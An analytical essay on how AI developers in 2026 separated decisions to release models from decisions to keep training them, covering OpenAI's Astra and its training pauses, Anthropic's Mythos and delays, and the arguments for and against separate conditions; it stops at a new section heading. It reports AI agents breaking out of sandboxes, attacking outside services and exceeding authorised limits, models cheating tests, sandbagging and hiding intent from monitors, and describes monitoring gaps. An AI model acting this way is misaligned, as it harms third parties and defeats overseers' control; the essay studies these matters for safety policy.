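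The rule can have some effect even if the line is not exact. Much of the work that makes models stronger, such as finding a more efficient way to pretrain them, could not plausibly qualify for the exemption. Anthropic would also gain little by breaking the rule as long as the older model is nearly as good, though the temptation will grow if the gap between models widens.

Better records would help with the doubtful cases. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. The same logs could show which tasks a new model worked on during its first 14 days, though someone outside the company would still have to read them.

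Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company, are the obvious candidates. In his commentary on Amodei's essay, Mowshowitz reports that they are not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This concern is a real obstacle, because a record of how a new model contributes to research would be among a developer's most valuable secrets. METR's review shows a partial solution. Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. An evaluator with access to the logs could likewise report, without revealing what the model had worked on, whether Anthropic had kept to the 14 days.

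## What the developers did in 2026 when models reached the thresholds

In 2026, OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both companies also withheld models and paused training, but their frameworks required only some of these actions. Most of the training pauses followed a security incident or a company's decision to raise its own standards.

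The table lists the main decisions in the order they began. The last column gives the most likely reading of the framework in force at the time.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Did a framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | General release | Limited outside access, and training of later models | No |
| OpenAI pauses training after the July incident | Some frontier RL for two weeks, and the largest run until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | No, at least at first |
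| OpenAI restricts work on Astra from 7 August | Release, and Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Probably |
| OpenAI pauses training again, 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of frontier models | Apparently, service to customers | Unclear |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra from 28 September | Release | Possibly RL on the base model | Probably |
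| Anthropic delays its next model, November to January | Pretraining, and general release of new frontier models | Existing products and other research | No |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June. METR evaluated an early version in March. In April, Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and called it too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches. Only selected outsiders were supposed to have access, but an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement.

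Anthropic almost certainly kept training in the meantime, which is the "withhold but train on" outcome. On 9 June it published a system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and at least part of their training probably took place while the preview was withheld.

The policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. Version 3.0 sets no level of ability at which release must stop. Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its meeting a research threshold, and it did not announce that it had done so until November.

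Amodei later presented the decision as a sacrifice. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October Amodei cited the four months in defence of Anthropic's "race to the top", the strategy of adopting responsible practices that rivals then feel pressure to copy. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

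That is a commercial cost, and Anthropic may have recovered some of it by using strong models internally. Mythos may account for part of the rise in Claude's share of the company's research between February and August. The four months show that Anthropic would delay sales of a model, but not whether it would stop training one.

### OpenAI's pause after the July incident

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they had also broken into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

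The company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued under stricter controls.

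OpenAI gives no dates for the two-week pause. If it began when OpenAI disclosed the attack, it ended around 4 August, a few days before the company warned that Astra might be Critical. In that case, the Critical threshold would have played no part in the decision to pause. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to stop training after a security incident, so the company appears to have paused voluntarily.

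According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company stressed that its new measures were part of a general tightening of standards as models improve, not just a reaction to the attack. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly because he expected similar developments at other companies.

OpenAI held its largest planned RL run for longer, delaying future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements for the training environment. If the hold began with the two-week pause, it lasted a little over five weeks. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

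An unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role in the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company has since deactivated it. The outcome for that model was "stop both", though OpenAI continued to develop other models that were at least as capable.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. The new monitoring permanently requires extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20 per cent of that used for the inference being monitored. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. These smaller interruptions to training are in addition to the large pauses that OpenAI's executives announce.

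### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgement and evaluations run over the previous few days. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

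OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

On 18 August, a "significant number" of Astra jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. Version 2 makes no exception for such work when development halts, so OpenAI was giving it a priority that the framework does not.

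The designation came on 1 September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did far better than Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

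In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It began the rollout on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The safeguards also inconvenienced ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the filters could flag legitimate work as misuse, even when it had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might then have to approve an action before the model could continue, while a task submitted through the API would stop.

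During August, OpenAI withheld Astra and stopped much of its training, but never all of it. That outcome was closer to "withhold but train on" than to "stop both". From 3 September, the outcome was "release and train on".

### The sequence and the framework's wording

OpenAI never halted all development of Astra, although version 2 of its framework calls for a halt at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on when the rule began to apply and what counts as specifying adequate safeguards.

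One possible starting date for the requirement to halt is 7 August. The framework does not clearly require a halt when a company cannot rule out that a model is Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as "required by the company's preparedness framework". If so, OpenAI can reply that it named the necessary controls on the same day. Only work that did not meet those controls then had to stop, and OpenAI paused that work.

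This is a fair reading of the word "specified", but it makes the halt much weaker than it sounds. A developer that has a list of controls ready when a model crosses the threshold never has to stop everything. It pauses only the jobs that don't yet comply, each until engineers bring it up to standard.

The other possible date is 1 September, when OpenAI made the designation. The largest RL run had resumed four days earlier, and a halt would have affected little except the smaller experimental runs, which the company was already holding back. The framework lets the developer decide when a model is Critical, so a developer can finish preparing its safeguards before the obligation to halt begins. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI timed the announcement for this reason, and it may have taken until September because it was still gathering evidence.

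Outsiders also cannot check whether the safeguards met a Critical standard, because OpenAI appears not to have published one. *Path to Astra* sets two aims for the safeguards, which are to prevent attackers from misusing the model and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. It reports test results for both aims but does not state what results would be good enough.

To test how easily Astra could be misused, OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks. It refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent would be alarming without the separate filters that check users' requests and the model's output.

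To measure unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very difficult tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test after the July incident, and a model might behave differently in situations unlike the test.

OpenAI states that these protections sufficiently minimise the risk for release. It does not say the same about development in that post, although version 2 requires sufficient safeguards at both stages. It does explain that unauthorised actions are also a danger during development, and it delayed the largest run until safeguards against them were in place.

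OpenAI therefore acted in line with the purpose of its training condition, and it can defend the sequence on a lenient reading of the text. Astra's development slowed for several weeks because of what the model might do inside the company. But the episode does not show that OpenAI would accept a full halt, or a delay longer than its engineers needed to improve its systems.

### The September pause

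Less than three weeks after the designation, OpenAI stopped again when a research model gained limited internet access during training. It contained the incident and paused work on its most capable models. On 1 October, it resumed RL training and internal inference, meaning its own use of the models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which dates its start to 20 September.

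OpenAI's September pause was shorter than its summer pause but covered more activities. In July and August, the company had paused RL on models meant for deployment while smaller training runs continued. In September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and restricted their use inside the company.

OpenAI used the time to test its own defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. Several found ways out. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and its ability to shut systems down, and barred live internet access from frontier training. It reported that it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors detecting it.

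An outside review gives some reason for caution about that assurance. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

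The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. OpenAI therefore decided alone to restart training, and outsiders could not question the decision beforehand.

It is unclear whether the framework required this pause, because OpenAI has not identified the research model or its capability level. If the model was Critical, as Astra officially was by then, the incident was good evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and OpenAI would have had to act. But the company presents the pause as its own choice. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited it as an example of the safety decisions it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

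OpenAI said that the pause hurt it competitively. Its sales probably suffered less, because the restrictions covered internal use and customers apparently kept access to Astra. These 11 days were therefore the nearest example in 2026 of "release but halt training". This outcome makes sense because customers used Astra behind filters and monitors, and the weakness was in the systems where OpenAI trained its models.

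The two pauses stopped important parts of OpenAI's RL training for a total of 25 days between late July and the start of October, a substantial interruption in an industry where new models appear every few weeks. Both times, OpenAI treated the problem as one it could fix quickly with better engineering.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

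Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. Further development had apparently made the model more capable but did not preserve its gain in alignment. A developer would miss such a change if it retested only for dangerous abilities and assumed that good behaviour carries over from one version to the next.

The framework probably required OpenAI to withhold the model. A version of a Critical model is likely to be Critical itself, and OpenAI had said publicly that it relied on alignment as one of its safeguards. The case for releasing a model that exceeded its authority in tests would have been considerably weaker, even with filters and monitoring.

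Training is harder to assess. According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI kept the base model, the version produced by pretraining, for further RL. If the report is right, OpenAI went from stopping both release and training in late September to withholding the model but training it further when RL resumed in October.

Keeping the base model would be reasonable if the bad behaviour came from the later stage of training. Engineers could return to it, change the rewards and repeat the later stage without losing the much larger investment in pretraining. The new training might also make the model more capable, so the decision would serve OpenAI's commercial interest as well as safety. The decision would be easier to defend if the company published what evidence of good behaviour it needed before the new training could continue.

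On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It said such decisions slow its releases, but gave no estimate of lost revenue.

### Anthropic's delays in the summer and in November

Anthropic also paused some training after security incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A month later it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

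Fortune (2026) describes some of the changes that accompanied this pause. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape or exploit its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. The company cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

The delay Amodei announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

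Mathur describes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* how Anthropic planned to use the time. It was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some of its senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams responsible for pretraining, RL and running the models. The company had also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

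Other research continued. Anthropic was improving its RL environments and pretraining data, and had begun to assess whether major new training methods were safe and easy to monitor before adopting them. This work should make the next model behave better, and some of it could also make it more capable. Customers could still use the models already on sale.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable ones (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had delayed some launches as a result. It had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its controls.

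The six weeks in the passage Johnson quotes apply to pretraining, but he applies them to the release of the latest model. The passage gives no end date for the pause in general release, which lasts until the classifiers improve and could be shorter or longer than six weeks. Amodei did not say when the release pause began, but it probably affects models stronger than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

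The two delays follow the division Anthropic had abandoned in February, under which release depended on protection against misuse and training depended on security. In November, Anthropic attributed its delay of releases to poor classifiers, and its delay of pretraining to concerns about weight security and alignment. The old condition for training had largely left out alignment.

But the policy in force no longer required either delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October disclosed a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Anthropic did not announce until 10 November, two weeks later, that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the dates do not suggest that meeting the threshold caused the pretraining delay.

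Appendix A's promises to delay would probably not have applied after 10 November either. Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, since Amodei argued that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also seems to have had no strong evidence that all its rivals were careful.

Amodei used the same closeness to explain why a six-week delay was a "substantial" loss. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months, so the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Eadicicco quotes him calling the delays to release and internal use "costly". Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

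Outsiders can do little to check how much the pretraining delay changed Anthropic's schedule. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. Tech Trenches still accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm when pretraining began if their access extended to training schedules.

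In November, Anthropic came close to "stop both" when it kept new frontier models off the general market and delayed the next generation. As far as its announcements show, it did not stop RL on models it had already pretrained, so some further training probably continued. Much recent progress has come from RL, so Anthropic could have gained a good deal of capability during the six weeks.

### Google DeepMind

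Google appears not to have announced a comparable pause in training, though it also had an incident to respond to. KTVU reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. In October, Google responded to the warning about Gemini 4 Argon by adding safeguards and did not announce a training pause, which places Argon under "release and train on".

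Google may have held back individual training runs without announcing it. Its framework doesn't require it to halt training or to disclose a halt publicly, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it never slowed down.

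## The argument that the separation follows the risks

Separate conditions for release and training make sense if the two decisions create different dangers. Failing filters are a reason to withhold the current model but not to cancel the next one, while poor security is a reason to stop training, because further training makes the weights more worth stealing. Amodei draws a similar line in his November essay. He writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how developers test them, while the danger of losing control depends on careful training, on being able to inspect the model, and on developers' willingness to hold it back.

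On this argument, neither decision should automatically settle the other. It rests on five premises, all of them open to serious objections.

### Misuse by outsiders depends on access

People outside a company can misuse its model only if they can get answers from it. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists three kinds of evidence that a malicious customer could not use a model to cause severe harm. The company might show that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks, that monitoring catches abusers before they do too much damage, or that everyone with access is trustworthy. These safeguards control who can use the model and what they can do with it. They do not require a less capable model, and a company can tighten most of them without retraining.

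Mowshowitz, one of the developers' more persistent critics, accepts much of this argument. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Anthropic followed the same reasoning when it postponed launches over weak misuse safeguards, as Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports.

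But someone who steals a model's weights can use the model even if the company never releases it. If the company's security is weak, the elaborate protections around its product may reassure people more than they should.

That is a good reason to require security but a poor reason to tie security to release, because withdrawing the product does not make the weights safer. Filters and security also stop different people. A novice who wants help with a poison cannot break into a data centre, and an intelligence service capable of breaking in has little need for jailbreaks. As with Anthropic's argument about insiders, this distinction holds only if the thief does not publish the weights.

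Release does make one kind of copying easier. Customers can collect a model's answers and use them to train their own model, which then has some of the original's abilities and none of its filters. A company can watch for customers who do this on a large scale, so this is one of the dangers that safeguards on access address.

### Theft and misbehaviour can come before release

A model can do harm before it has any customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and in September another of its models reached the internet from a training run. OpenAI's framework accordingly lists different evidence for showing that a misaligned model won't cause harm by itself. The evidence can show that the model is unable to act alone, has dependable values, follows instructions reliably, works under effective oversight, or lacks the permissions it would need, and vetting customers doesn't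 help establish any of these.

The protections a company can rely on also change as a model moves towards release. In November OpenAI explained that during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, it depends more on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Employees who use the model for practical work can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). OpenAI then relies more on alignment, real-time monitoring and protections built into the surrounding system. A model could therefore be safe enough to train in a sandbox but still unfit for customers, or even for the company's own engineers.

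Mowshowitz raised the main difficulty when OpenAI published its beta framework in 2023. A company that stops only after a model reaches a critical level has already built a critical model. He would rather the company stop as soon as further training could plausibly reach that level, and he asked whether a company that did reach it should go back to an earlier version. The same objection applies to the halt in version 2. The risk of theft or escape may be highest in the days just after a model reaches the critical level, because its abilities are new and the company designed its safeguards for a weaker model.

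He objects to where the line is drawn, and answering him would take a training condition that applies earlier. OpenAI's security requirement at the High level partly provides one. Version 2 does less about misbehaviour, especially outside cybersecurity, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards must give. Anyone who accepts that models can do harm before release should want a stricter training condition than the one in OpenAI's published framework, so reasoning from the risks does not always favour the company that wants to keep training.

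### A successor's dangers come from further training

Selling a model does not by itself make it more capable. If a company is mainly worried about abilities that no existing model has, it can avoid creating them by not training a stronger model, and withdrawing its current model would add little protection. Anthropic's November delay followed this pattern and left the current models available, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

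In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had come to believe that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. Limits on access to a model cannot slow that growth.

The argument is weakest on the word "successor", because RL can strengthen the same model without new pretraining, and perhaps without a new name. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* acknowledges that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". Under version 2 of the framework, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless the company has reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. A company could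 halt "the next model" and still reach similar capabilities by improving the current one in small steps.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long a halt in pretraining alone would delay dangerous capabilities. He uses a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues makes these capabilities arrive a median of two to three days later, which is about 6 per cent of the six weeks. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's case resembles the one he modelled, since Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research and development continued inside the company.

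The estimate comes from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. But the mechanism is plausible. While the large training run is on hold, other researchers keep improving the methods it will eventually use.

A developer can fix the premise by defining a successor by what it can do. Any pretraining or RL that might produce a clearly more capable system would then count as training a successor, even if the company didn't plan to give the result a new version number. OpenAI did something like this in August when it held back its largest RL run. Under this definition, the condition requires tests at intervals during RL, because the start of a pretraining run no longer marks the start of a successor.

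A halt in training would not prevent improvements that involve no training. OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model may later do, because people keep finding better tools and techniques for using it. A model can therefore become more dangerous during a halt, so a company that continues to serve it should keep testing it.

### Repairing a model requires training

If a company stopped all training of a faulty model, the fault would remain. The alignment techniques that OpenAI described in August mostly involve training. OpenAI improves its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that they detect unsafe actions. It also trains models to report their actions more honestly and discourages them from exploiting weaknesses in their tests.

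While its largest run was on hold, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and to gather evidence of alignment. Stopping that work too would have made it difficult to get the evidence OpenAI was waiting for, so a halt with no exceptions could have become permanent without anyone intending it.

An exemption for safety training, however, may let through capability gains, some of which result directly from the safety work. Suppose engineers never leave a model alone for more than an hour because it often strays from its instructions on longer jobs. If safety training fixes this, the company can let the model work unattended for a day and it will get through far more research, although it knows no more than before. A hacker who stole the model could also leave it to carry out far more of an attack.

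Other gains carry over to later work. A reward model that gets better at spotting false solutions also gives a more accurate signal for teaching mathematics or programming, and engineers are free to use it in the next capabilities run.

Safety training may even hide a fault. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If engineers penalize the model for writing this, it might still cheat but stop writing down its intention.

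For these reasons, the label "safety training" is a poor basis for an exemption. A company could instead judge each run by its effects. Before the halt began, it would choose tests for dangerous abilities and decide how much each score could rise. After every safety run, it would test a version of the model that almost never refuses, as OpenAI already does in its capability tests. It would discard any version whose score on any test rose more than allowed.

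The company would have to compare the model after each training run with the model as it stood when the halt began. Suppose the model scored 61 on a cybersecurity test at that point and the margin is two points. If the company compared each run only with the previous one, ten runs that each added 1.5 points would all pass, and the model would finish at 76.

The method has drawbacks. A company would sometimes have to discard a safer model because it was also more capable, and its staff would still remember what they had learned from building it. Small changes in a score might be noise. The method also assumes that the model performs as well as it can in the tests, which a deceptive model might not do.

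Safety work also involves using models. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic's exemption from its 14-day wait covers only models the company has confirmed are safe to use internally. An exemption for safety training could have a similar condition, so that a company could not start a run just by calling it safety work.

### Supervised release tests the safeguards

In the same commentary on the beta, Mowshowitz wrote that no small team, however skilled, can uncover a model's full abilities or risks the way internet users will after release. If he is right, a developer that never releases a model can't be fully sure how well its safeguards work.

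A supervised release reduces the guesswork while limiting who can do harm. Anthropic chose technology and cybersecurity companies as the outside users of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a larger programme, which the company was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Participants could get a variant of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity. Such users can show a developer where filters block legitimate work and what people do with a model when filters are looser.

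Users whom the developer chose for being trustworthy are much less likely to show how the filters would fare against determined attackers. Those attackers gain access at general release, when a mistake matters most. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer would have to observe about three million independent attempts without a success, and assume that attackers would not change their methods. Observing attempts is a reasonable way to learn about a product that occasionally gives rude answers, but one successful attempt involving a biological weapon could be a catastrophe.

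OpenAI concedes part of this in a footnote to its framework. The company calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but accepts that new kinds of severe harm may require significant safeguards before any such harm occurs.

Developers can also learn a lot without releasing anything. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident, so it should have been expected to catch it. The September escape was a fairer test because it was live. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began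 reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Replays and internal incidents are better evidence of what a model does by itself than of what strangers will try to do with it. Supervised release is therefore still useful, but for fewer purposes than the premise suggests. It can improve safeguards that have already passed demanding tests and reveal failures from which everyone can recover. Uncertainty about whether a model's safeguards work does not justify releasing it.

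### A worked example in invented units

A calculation with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. In this example, a model causes 10 units of expected harm per year through use by outsiders, 4 through the risk of theft and 3 through internal use. Training its successor adds 12. The company can use safeguards to cut the harm from outside use from 10 to 1, and it can remove the 12 by halting the successor's training.

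| Decision | Outside use | Theft | Internal use | Successor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards, train on | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 29 |
| Release with safeguards, train on | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 20 |
| Withhold, train on | 0 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Release without safeguards, halt the successor | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Release with safeguards, halt the successor | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
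| Withhold, halt the successor | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

With these numbers, halting the successor does more good than fixing the filters, and doing both lowers the total from 29 to 8. Withholding a model that already has good safeguards lowers the total by only one unit, whether or not the company trains a successor. Separate conditions work well in such a case, because the company can decide about release without knowing what it will do about training.

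Now suppose that revenue from the release pays for more chips and researchers, so the successor arrives sooner or with greater abilities and its harm rises from 12 to 15. The total harm is then 23 units if the company releases the model with safeguards while training continues, and still 19 if it withholds the model, so the release adds 4 units instead of 1. If the company halts the successor, the release still adds only 1.

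The difference can change whether the company should release the model. If the model's benefits to customers are worth 3 units, the release is worthwhile during a halt but not while training continues. The company therefore has to decide whether to continue training before it can decide whether to release.

Revenue could also pay for better security. If that cut the harm from theft from 4 to 1, the total would fall back to 20 and the release would again add one unit. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, and both probably vary a great deal between companies.

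Separate conditions are still useful despite this link, because filters don't protect against theft and stopping a training run doesn't protect against jailbreaks. But the link means that a review of one release can be too narrow. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of "the proposed deployment", so it could approve the release in this example without counting the 3 extra units. Anthropic could count them in its joint judgement about training and release.

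### A biology-capable model with strong filters

A company that has halted training may still be selling the model that prompted the halt. If the argument is right, the company may continue to serve that model as long as doing so adds little to the danger that caused the halt and the evidence for the model's safeguards is still sound.

A company might have a model that can help novices make known biological weapons. The model's filters have held up under sustained attack, and its weights are safe from ordinary criminals, but the company has stopped training because it could not protect a stronger model from state hackers. In that case, the company may reasonably keep selling the current model. Withdrawing it would leave the weights where they are, and customers would lose a useful product without anyone becoming noticeably safer.

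The answer is less reassuring if the model has reached the higher threshold and can help an expert create a new pathogen. OpenAI believes that spreading this ability could lead to millions of deaths, with few defences available to society. Suppose 2,000 people a year seriously try to misuse the model and the filters stop 99.9 per cent of them, so that two get through. If those two are trying to make a known weapon, they still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and investigators know roughly what to look for. But the same failure rate may be far too high if the two are experts who get help with a new pathogen.

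The company could then restrict the model to a few vetted laboratories, or stop it from helping anyone with the most dangerous parts of biology. A general release would need much stronger evidence than most filters could provide. The more harm a failure of the filters would cause, therefore, the stronger they have to be, even when the halt was for an unrelated reason.

### A model that automates AI research

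For a model that can do most of an AI researcher's job, the main danger is that it will help build its successor. Strong filters that block help with weapons and hacking hardly affect this danger. If the company halts training but lets the model design experiments, improve algorithms and prepare data, it will resume training with better methods and regain much of the lost time.

Lifland's projections suggest that limits on using new models for AI research matter a great deal. If developers waited 14 days before using each new model this way throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are medians with wide uncertainty.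 They are not directly comparable with his figure of two to three days for Anthropic's pretraining delay, because that delay happens once and the waiting period applies to every new model.

A real halt would therefore have to cover the company's own use of the model for capabilities research. But customers could do the same research, and some might be rival developers. If a company barred its own staff from using the model but sold it to competitors, it would slow its own progress while speeding up theirs, and the total danger might not fall at all.

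A developer could try to block AI research in the product. That would be hard, because much AI research looks like ordinary programming and data analysis, and a filter strict enough to stop it would also block harmless work by many paying customers. Limits on scale might work better, because a student who asks for help with a small neural network adds almost nothing to the danger, while a customer who runs thousands of copies of the model around the clock on training experiments adds a lot and is easier to notice.

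If the company cannot enforce such limits, the separation largely no longer holds, because customers would use the released model for the same activity that the halt is meant to slow. The company should then probably not serve the model during the halt. It could sell a weaker version or an older model for most of the same purposes.

### A model suspected of deceiving its testers

Every safeguard that depends on testing becomes doubtful if the model may have manipulated the tests. OpenAI anticipates one form of this, sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use, for example by hiding an ability. If this happens, the company plans to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a conservative upper limit for the model's real ability.

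An upper limit deals with hidden abilities, but it doesn't show how the model will behave when it has no reason to expect a test. A company that assumes the worst about a model's abilities might still assume it will behave well. If a High or Critical model is found to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI also requires the case for its safety to hold up despite that tendency.

The company can then no longer rely on claims that the model has good values or follows instructions, but it can still rely on limits that work whatever the model's aims are. A version that answers questions but cannot run code, send messages or remember earlier conversations has few ways to act on a hidden aim, though it could still give a customer subtly bad advice. An autonomous agent with access to customers' systems has more ways to act on one. The company should withdraw that product until it understands what happened,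 and give customers an older model that it has better reason to trust.

After stopping the product, the company still has to decide what to do about training. It needs to experiment on the model to find the cause, and some experiments will involve training it. Yet training the model until it passes the tests could teach it to deceive more carefully. Investigators should keep an untouched copy, work in isolation, and hold back some tests that they never use in training.

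The hardest part is deciding how much suspicion justifies withdrawing a model. Testers will probably have some doubts about every highly capable model, so withdrawing each one at the first odd result would leave none on sale. Waiting for proof would be worse, because a model that deceives well leaves little proof. A company could set the standard in advance, for instance by committing to withdraw an agent if the same deceptive behaviour appears in several independent tests and nobody can explain it within two weeks.

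The suspicion should also extend to any successor that learned from the model's answers or was built with its help. The successor could inherit a fault along with the first model's abilities, and the first model's work may have affected the tests that would reveal that fault. Until investigators rule this out, the company has reason to hold back both models and stop training the newer one.

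## The argument that the separation is a commercial convenience

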